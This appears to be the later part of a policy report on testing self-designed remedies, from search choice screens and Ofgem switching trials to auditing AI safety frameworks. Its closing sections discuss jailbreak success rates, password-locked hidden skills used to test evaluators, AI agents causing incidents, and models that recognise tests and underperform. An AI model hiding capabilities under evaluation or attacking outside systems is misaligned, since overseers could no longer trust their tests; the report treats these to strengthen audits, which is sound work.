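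Other writers draw on nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to make developers prove that risks stay below a set limit, to hold them liable for disasters and to investigate near misses. These proposals borrow the parts that do not depend on the operator's good intentions. The risk limit is the hardest to apply to AI, because engineers can estimate how often a pump fails far better than anyone can estimate how often an AI model will help a terrorist.

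*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also raises this objection to comparisons with clinical trials and aviation. AI changes so fast that a check before release is a "moving target", and people disagree more about what to measure than they do for a medicine or an aircraft. The paper still presents those industries as useful examples of what a mature system could look like.

The sharpest criticism is about independence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. It acknowledges that several have voluntarily delayed or restricted models, but objects that no institution could force them to. That changed in Europe in August 2026, when the Commission gained enforcement powers. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI systems in use, some technical proofs of compliance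 mean little unless a trusted outsider verifies them, and that pure self-regulation does not provide one.

That weakness can be fixed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews, although it leaves open which organisations have the skills to carry them out. History suggests that governments may not require such reviews until something goes badly wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States made approval of new medicines mandatory only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, and tightened aviation standards after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. It also notes an exception in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which industry leaders championed because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential unless the federal government improved safety standards.

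### Five predictions

These predictions run to the end of 2028. The percentages are judgments based on the record, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably choose different ones.

1. **Developers will keep duties to publish better than duties to delay a release (85%).** Publishing is cheap, and anyone can notice a missing document. Delaying a model costs sales, and the duty usually depends on the developer's own tests. Companies that signed the White House commitments did much better at reporting what their models could do than at showing that they protected the models' weights. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are a warning that even publishing duties can fail. Independent reviews would refute the prediction if they found that developers met their release conditions as reliably as their publishing deadlines.

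2. **When a developer rates its own model above a threshold, it will usually add safeguards and release the model within three months (80%).** Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted extra safeguards on uncertain evidence, so the frameworks do affect their conduct. But no framework has yet clearly kept a finished model off the market for long. The prediction would fail if developers regularly released such models without new safeguards, or regularly held them back for longer.

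3. **Most large developers will still not state how much risk they accept in numbers (70%).** All twelve companies in the 2025 comparison scored below 25% on this point. Laws that punish broken promises also discourage precise ones. The EU's code could push the other way, because it sets criteria that a framework must meet. If most of the largest developers published a maximum probability for a defined level of harm, the prediction would be wrong.

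4. **People whom the developer does not pay will be the first to reveal most serious breaches (70%).** Rivals discovered Microsoft's missing choice screen, a student exposed Google's tracking in Safari, and Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack by its agents. Facebook's paid assessor, by contrast, passed the company while Cambridge Analytica was collecting data. OpenAI's new outside assessors may do better, since they should have more access. To refute the prediction, developers or their paid reviewers would have to be the first to disclose at least half of the serious breaches that later come to light.

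5. **Developers will make their most expensive improvements mainly after an accident, a complaint or a legal threat (65%).** Apple improved its browser choice screen after the Commission opened an investigation, and Google dropped its auction after rivals complained. Google DeepMind's rules on internal use are a counterexample, because the company added them in 2025 without any public disaster. AI incidents are now so common that almost any improvement will follow one, so only an incident that exposed the same weakness should count. The prediction fails if most of the costly improvements have no such trigger in the year before them.

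## How can a regulator test whether a self-designed remedy works?

Complaints and accidents have exposed many weak remedies, but often only after months or years of use. A regulator can find a weakness sooner by planning a test before the remedy starts. Once every user sees the new screen or is charged the new fee, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and the firm can report whichever figure looks best.

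### Four decisions to make before launch

1. State the outcome the remedy should change, and by how much.
2. Measure that outcome before the launch, and choose a comparison group that will not get the remedy or will get it later.
3. Secure the data, in enough detail to check how the firm produced it.
4. Write down which result will trigger a redesign.

A regulator needs to choose carefully which outcome to measure, because a remedy can change what people do without helping them. In its guide to experiments, the CMA (2023) describes a trial in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, removed the option of making only the minimum monthly repayment on a debt. Borrowers paid more each month but did not clear their debts any faster. In a Danish experiment with 1,463 children, clearer labels raised the share who recognised an influencer's advertisement from 62%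 to 70%, but the children still tended to prefer the products they had just seen.

The DMA does not specify an outcome for each duty. Bruegel's *Compliance principles for the Digital Markets Act* (2023) points out that the law does not require, for instance, that half of iPhone users adopt a rival app store. The Commission asked gatekeepers to explain how their measures met the law's goals. According to *The Metrics of the DMA's Success*, a critical paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, gatekeepers avoided definite answers because the Commission could later hold them to any indicator they named. A regulator can reduce that fear by requiring a firm to change its design after a poor result, but fining it only if a breach is proved.

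A comparison group shows what would have happened without the remedy. Dutch officials found one by luck when an online platform began labelling search results that suppliers had paid to promote. For a time the label appeared on the website but not in the app, although both ranked suppliers in the same way. The officials compared the two and found that the label had no statistically significant effect overall on purchases from those suppliers, though purchases by inexperienced customers showed a relative fall of 2.6%. They then tested other wordings on volunteers. Only 32% could correctly explain "sponsored", compared with 50–55% for "paid position".

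The CMA's *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), which proposes new rules for search choice screens in the UK, illustrates the third decision. It would make Google report how many devices should show the screen, how many did, and what people chose. Comparing the first two numbers would have exposed Microsoft's missing browser screen within months. But the monitoring plan sets no threshold for any of these figures that would require Google to redesign the screen.

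Without such a level, both sides can argue about the results afterwards. The number of possible measures makes this worse. If a regulator judges a useless remedy on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. The CMA therefore aims to fix its method of analysis in a written protocol before an experiment starts, and to publish a summary where it can. The FCA's *When and how we use field trials* describes a similar commitment.

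### How many people does a test need?

A randomised test gives the most reliable comparison. A computer assigns each person to one design by chance, so the groups should be alike in everything else, including traits that nobody has measured. If enough people take part, a clear difference between the groups' choices probably comes from the design.

"Enough" depends mostly on how small a difference the regulator wants to detect. Regulators and researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If p₁ is the share of people who choose a rival under the old design and p₂ the share under the new one, each group needs about

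n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 people.

| Share choosing a rival | People needed per design |
|---|---|
| Rises from 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| Rises from 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Rises from 2% to 2.2% | 80,000 |

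An outside researcher who has to recruit and pay volunteers can rarely afford 80,000 of them per design, but that is a small number for a large platform. The UK had between 40 and 50 million active Android devices in February 2025, so two groups of 80,000 would involve at most 0.4% of them. The CMA values the time a person spends on the proposed screen at about 14p, or roughly £22,000 for all 160,000 users.

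### BEUC's test of seven choice screens

BEUC's *An effective choice screen under the Digital Markets Act* (2023) shows that regulators can learn a lot from a smaller test. BEUC commissioned the design firm Bonanza to test seven mock-up screens on about 1,450 people from across the EU. Each person saw one design and chose a search engine.

| Design | Effect on the share choosing Google |
|---|---|
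| 1. Copy of Google's existing Android screen | Baseline |
| 2. No logos | Higher |
| 3. Longer descriptions in the list | Higher |
| 4. Google placed below the part visible without scrolling | Lower |
| 5. A screen explaining the choice beforehand | Higher |
| 6. An information screen about each engine a person selects | Lower |
| 7. Designs 4 and 6 combined, with little-known engines at the top | Higher |

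On average, 79% of the people who saw the first six designs chose Google. Surprisingly, explaining the choice in advance seemed to help Google, and so did combining the two features that had each worked alone. The seventh design also moved the better-known rivals down the page, so people who disliked Google but wanted a familiar name had to look harder for one.

These differences may also be due to chance. If Bonanza divided the participants evenly, each design had about 200, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 12 percentage points. Bonanza also tested the seventh design in a later round, which makes its comparison with the others less reliable. The experiment offers good ideas for a larger test, but it is too small to settle which screen a gatekeeper should use.

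BEUC concludes more broadly that choice screens promote alternatives, because 79% is well below Google's market share of more than 90%. The experiment cannot establish this, because every participant saw a choice screen. People may also choose more adventurously in a mock-up than on a phone they will use every day.

DuckDuckGo's research has the same problem. The company reports on its blog, Spread Privacy, that 75.8% of people chose Google when it was on the last page of a mock-up menu, compared with 80.8% in an earlier test. The margins of error were 4.4 and 4.2 points. The margin for the difference is √(4.4² + 4.2²), or about 6 points, so the 5-point fall could be chance. In another post in 2020, which BEUC cites, DuckDuckGo predicted that choice screens would probably cut Google's mobile share by around 20%. The real Android screen cut it by less than one percentage point.

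Mozilla ran a much larger experiment, with 12,000 people in three countries, according to Thubron's *Mozilla warns of potential dark patterns in new browser choice screens*. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) reports that well-designed screens led more people to choose independent browsers and to choose a browser they expected to keep. Mozilla stood to gain from that result, as DuckDuckGo did from its own, so a regulator should repeat such experiments before relying on them.

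### Measuring whether people get what they want

A fall in Google's share is a doubtful measure of whether a choice screen is fair, because moving Google out of sight will lower its share even among people who prefer it. Refusal rates on consent screens have the same problem, since a screen's design can change how many people refuse regardless of what they prefer.

Researchers can avoid this by giving participants a goal and counting how many reach it. In *Active choices*, a British experiment on privacy settings, each participant selected a fictional person with known preferences and chose four settings for that person. A simplified slider raised the share of correct settings from 65% to 87%. A regulator could test Meta's consent screens by asking some people to choose for someone who wants less tracking and others to choose for someone who likes personalised advertising. A neutral design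 should let both groups succeed about equally often.

The Paris School of Economics (2025) describes a way to measure the harm in money. Researchers assign a value to each feature of an imaginary product and pay participants according to what they choose. Suppose the better of two products is worth €10 to them and the other €8. On a plain page, 10% choose the worse product, so the average loss is €0.20. If a green badge next to the worse product raises that share to 30%, the average loss rises to €0.60, so the badge costs people €0.40 per choice. The method works best for measuring steering and confusion, because researchers cannot assign participants a real attachment to their own privacy.

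### Small tests, staggered launches and automated audits

A regulator can find some obvious faults by testing a remedy on a few people. *Designing Better Digital Competition Remedies* (Petrie, 2025) describes how Mozilla asked 26 people in Germany to change their default browser, half on Apple's iOS and half on Windows. The DMA requires this to be easy. On iOS, the setting disappeared when Safari was already the default. On Windows, many people mistook a page promoting Microsoft's browser, Edge, for the general settings, and several wrongly believed they had changed their default. Apple has since fixed some of the problems.

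If a fault affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of 13 people will run into it is almost 95%. A test this small can therefore reveal a serious fault, but it can't measure how many customers are affected. Mozilla also interviewed 108 people about four early ideas for promoting browser choice and learned that many dismiss pop-ups that interrupt another task. A regulator could hold similar interviews while the firm is still in the early stages of its design.

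A staggered launch suits changes that will eventually reach everyone. The firm introduces the remedy in some regions first, preferably chosen at random, and the others serve as the comparison until they get it too. Researchers who studied Firefox had to compare the EU with other countries because the DMA's browser screens arrived across the EU in the same month. Apple missed another chance for a test when it revised its screen in December 2024. If it had shown half of its users the new version and the other half the old one again, the results would have separated the effect of the better design from the effect of asking twice.

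The CMA estimates that field experiments can take 6, 12 or even 18 months. This delay is a drawback when rivals are losing customers, although a staggered launch lets some of them benefit during the test.

Automated audits can run every day. A script opens a browser or an app as a user would, taps each button and records what appears. The Austrian *Platform Compliance Study* developed such tools to check platforms against EU law and compared two programs, Selenium and Appium, for monitoring mobile websites. A script can detect a missing screen, but not that people wrongly believe they have changed their browser, as several did in Mozilla's test.

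The CMA has done a manual version, in which its staff counted four to six steps to change Chrome's default search engine on a phone, depending on the device. It is considering further audits of what users experience.

### Who can order a trial?

Regulators have often relied on firms to volunteer for trials. Ofcom's *Trialling consumer remedies* describes how BT, Britain's largest landline company, agreed to try different ways of encouraging its customers to look for better deals. The CMA warns that these volunteers may differ from the rest of the industry. A firm that expects an embarrassing result is also unlikely to volunteer.

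Since January 2025, UK law has given the CMA two ways to require tests of remedies. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, it can order an "implementation trial" after investigating a whole market. It must first publish what it wants to test, how it will assess the effect and when the trial will end, and allow at least 15 days for comments. These trials cover only information for consumers, unless the government extends them. The CMA could therefore test the wording of a price notice, but probably not the level of a fee.

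The second power, in section 69 of the Act, is broader. It lets the CMA demand information that a firm does not yet have. The CMA can require the firm to generate that information by changing how it treats some or all of its users, or by performing a specified test. This in effect lets the CMA order a randomised experiment on a live platform.

Google's choice screen would be a good place to use such a test. Under the version of the proposal published in September 2026, Chrome users on desktop computers and Apple devices would see up to 12 search services, including AI assistants, and could not skip the screen. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they could also try a new service for at least a week. The CMA published the responses on 26 October and was still analysing them (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

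Google objects that showing the screen on a device already in use will interrupt people. The CMA answers that Google regularly interrupts Chrome users with its own prompts. An experiment could settle much of this dispute by showing the screen to some users every year and to others only once, then comparing how many switch, how many switch back and how many close the browser in response.

### A trial that changed a remedy

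Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a trial to test a competition remedy. In June 2016 the CMA proposed that Ofgem run a database of customers who had stayed on expensive default tariffs, so that rival suppliers could send them offers. Ofgem (2017) said it would refine the design where necessary, and began with a small randomised trial of how customers responded to the rivals' letters and to the chance to opt out.

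Ofgem then tried a collective switch, in which customers received an offer of a particular cheaper tariff and help with comparing others. It ran five randomised trials, sending three letters to people who had been on a default tariff for at least three years. In one trial, 22.4% of them switched, compared with 2.6% of similar customers who heard nothing about the offer, according to Ofgem's *Eight times as many people get a better deal*. Those who switched saved around £300 on average. About half chose the tariff in the offer, and the rest found another.

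Ofgem's *Record numbers of people save money* concludes that this kind of help did not require the database. Besides the trials, Ofgem's cap on default tariffs was another reason for dropping it. By then the cap had removed around £1 billion of harm to loyal customers, according to USave's *Ofgem scraps database of disengaged energy customers*.

Across Ofgem's whole programme, 94,000 of 1.1 million customers switched. This total overstates the effect because some would have switched anyway, and only the control groups show how many. Ofgem had no money at stake in the original idea, so it was free to abandon it. A firm usually does have money at stake in a remedy it has designed, which is a good reason to let someone else analyse the results.

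### Four questions to ask about an AI safety framework

A developer makes several promises in a safety framework and can keep one while breaking another, so an auditor needs a separate test for each.

| Question | Method | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its procedure? | Compare randomly chosen records with the framework | A required step is missing or came too late |
| Would its tests detect a dangerous capability? | Give the testers models that secretly have it | The testers miss it |
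| Do the safeguards hold? | Have outsiders attack them, and count the successes | More attacks succeed than the framework allows |
| Does the developer report incidents? | Compare its list with an independent one | Many incidents appear on only one list |

Outsiders can answer part of the first question from public documents, as the Midas Project did when it noticed that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing. Answering the rest requires internal records, and the auditor should choose which ones to read. If 5% of the records contain a lapse, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling makes little sense for model releases, because each developer has few enough for an auditor to check them all.

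Following the procedure achieves little if the tests cannot detect what they are meant to detect. To check the tests, a developer can train a copy of a model to hide a skill unless the user types a password. The auditor then mixes this copy with ordinary models and asks the testers to find it. If they fail, the developer should not treat their negative results on other models as reassuring. The skill can be harmless, such as using an obscure programming language, although success with a harmless skill does not guarantee success with a dangerous one.

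The assessors OpenAI has invited to work on its premises, including METR and Apollo Research, would be well placed to run such a test. A second team could also examine the same model with better tools and more time. If the second team finds much stronger capabilities, the first team's tests were too weak.

### Do the safeguards hold?

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), produced with help from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that important gaps remained in the evidence about how well safeguards work in practice. In developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten tries at getting around a model's safeguards with specially written inputs succeeded about half the time. Newer models may do better, but the measured success rate still depends on how many tries attackers get.

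If half of all attackers get through within ten attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is only 6.7%, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. The developer could correctly report that its safeguards stopped 93% of attempts, even though 97% of attackers would get through within 50. A framework should therefore state how many attempts the safeguards must withstand.

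A perfect test score does not show that a remedy never fails. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to defeat it and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
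| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 out of a million dangerous requests would succeed. The calculation also assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones. Attackers learn from each other and keep trying new methods, so testing 300 variations on an old trick is weak evidence of how well a safeguard will handle a new one. Bengio and colleagues cite a public contest that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks, which suggests that a developer's own staff might miss many.

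Developers respond by layering safeguards. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%, but if the same disguises fool both, together they still miss 10%. An auditor should test the layers together as well as separately, because multiplying their individual failure rates can greatly understate how many attacks get through.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

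An auditor can estimate how many incidents occurred by checking how many appear on both of two independently compiled lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second.

Suppose a developer's log contains 30 incidents, an outside investigator finds 20, and 10 appear on both. The investigator has found 20 incidents, half of which the developer had recorded. If the developer recorded half of all incidents, the total is

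30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists contain 40 different incidents between them, so about 20 are probably missing from both.

The estimate depends on how many incidents the lists share. It would be 40 with 15 shared incidents and 120 with five. It also assumes that the lists are independent, which they rarely are, because dramatic incidents tend to appear on both and quiet ones on neither. If there were 20 dramatic incidents, each with a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and 100 quiet ones, each with a 5% chance, each list would contain about 23 incidents and they would share about 16. The estimate would then be 32, although the true total is 120.

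For this reason the method cannot show how many incidents OpenAI has had. OpenAI supplied both of the available figures, more than 80 incidents disclosed to investigators and 27 disclosed to the public. If all 27 public cases are among the 80, the formula returns 80. A useful second list would have to come from another source, such as the companies whose systems the agents reached, or an auditor who searches a random sample of the developer's computer logs.

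With the developer's permission, an auditor could also stage harmless warning signs, such as an AI agent trying to contact a forbidden address, and measure how many reach the incident log and how quickly. This would test the developer's reporting system directly, although employees who suspect a drill may report more carefully than usual.

### When firms and models adapt to the test

A firm that knows the measure can improve its score without improving the remedy. If the CMA judged Google only by how many people pick a rival on the choice screen, Google could score well and win those users back later. Chrome already shows a prompt on desktop when a search extension tries to change the default, and the CMA thinks its wording may unduly discourage switching. Google says the prompt protects people from malicious extensions. The CMA agrees that such extensions are a risk, but wants a confirmation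 in neutral language. Measuring which search engine people use three months later would also help, because a firm would find it harder to influence that figure by redesigning a single screen.

Regulators can also keep some details of a test secret, use several measures and change them from time to time. An automated audit should run on ordinary devices with ordinary internet addresses, or the firm's software might detect the audit and show a better screen than users see.

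An AI model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in real use, or perform worse than it can, even if its developer did nothing to cause this. Testers can copy tasks from real use, remove obvious signs of a test and compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. None of these methods is reliable enough to prove that the model did not notice the test. A bad result should therefore count for more than a good one, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can do so, while one that fails may have held back.

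Confidentiality limits who can check the results. In its published proposal for Google, the CMA replaced many figures with phrases such as "a large majority", so readers cannot calculate how much difference a new screen might make. The CMA wants Google to publish a non-confidential version of each compliance report, which would help most if it included rounded counts for each version of the screen. An auditor of AI safeguards could publish how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded and how long they took, and share the methods only with the developer and the regulator.

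Some harms are too rare to count. Nobody will run a trial in which some countries have safeguards against AI-assisted pandemics and others do not. Regulators have to rely on near misses and tests of individual safeguards, and they will still have to judge what those results imply about the risk of a disaster.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a firm designs a choice screen that should raise rivals' share from 2% to 3%. The regulator could let the screen stay only if the firm shows a statistically significant improvement. Or it could let the screen stay unless the regulator shows that the improvement is smaller than one percentage point. The table gives the approximate chance that the firm keeps its design under each rule.

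| People per group | Who must prove their case | A design that works | A design that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | Firm | 80% | 2.5% |
| 3,800 | Regulator | 97.5% | 12% |
| 400 | Firm | 15% | 2.5% |
| 400 | Regulator | 97.5% | 83% |

The side that bears the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it if the test is small. If that side is the regulator, the firm benefits from a weak test and has little reason to share data for a better one. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on the firm, which would then have good reason to run a large test and has millions of users to include in it.

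Even with 3,800 people per group, one in five designs that work would still fail the test. The regulator could allow a second test before it acts. A design that works would then fail both tests only 4% of the time, while a useless one would pass at least one about 5% of the time.

A regulator can put the burden on the firm by letting its permission to use its own design lapse after, say, 18 months unless the firm has shown by then that the design works. The underlying duty would stay in force. Microsoft's duty to show its browser screen, by contrast, ended in 2014 and nothing replaced it, so Microsoft only had to wait for it to end.

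The order also needs a fallback remedy that takes effect if the permission lapses. For a choice screen, this could be a standard design written by the regulator and shown to every existing user. For a fee, it could be a price of zero until the firm justifies a higher one. The fallback should be less attractive to the firm than an effective version of its own design, but not so harmful to users that the regulator would hesitate to apply it. Specifying it at the start saves the regulator from negotiating again after a failure, when the firm gains from every month of delay.

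UK law contains parts of this arrangement. An implementation trial must have an end date. The law firm Freshfields (2025) says that for up to ten years after a market investigation, the CMA can change remedies that prove ineffective. But Ashurst, another law firm, notes that after each review the CMA must wait two years before reviewing the same remedy again on its own initiative. A fallback in the original order could avoid that wait. Hausfeld's *Remedies under the DMCCA* explains that in digital markets the CMA can also use broader interventions, up to ordering a firm to sell part of its business. These are a useful threat, but each requires a new investigation.

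Lawmakers could apply the same idea to AI. A developer's framework would lapse after a year, or when the developer trained a much more capable model, unless outside reviewers had tested its procedures, capability tests, safeguards and incident reports. Until the developer passed, it would have to follow security and release rules set by the regulator. The law would have to require proof that developers can supply, such as evidence that their testers find a hidden skill and that their safeguards withstand a stated number of attempts by skilled outsiders. Requiring proof that a disaster is a one-in-a-million event would amount to a ban, because no developer can run enough trials to show it.
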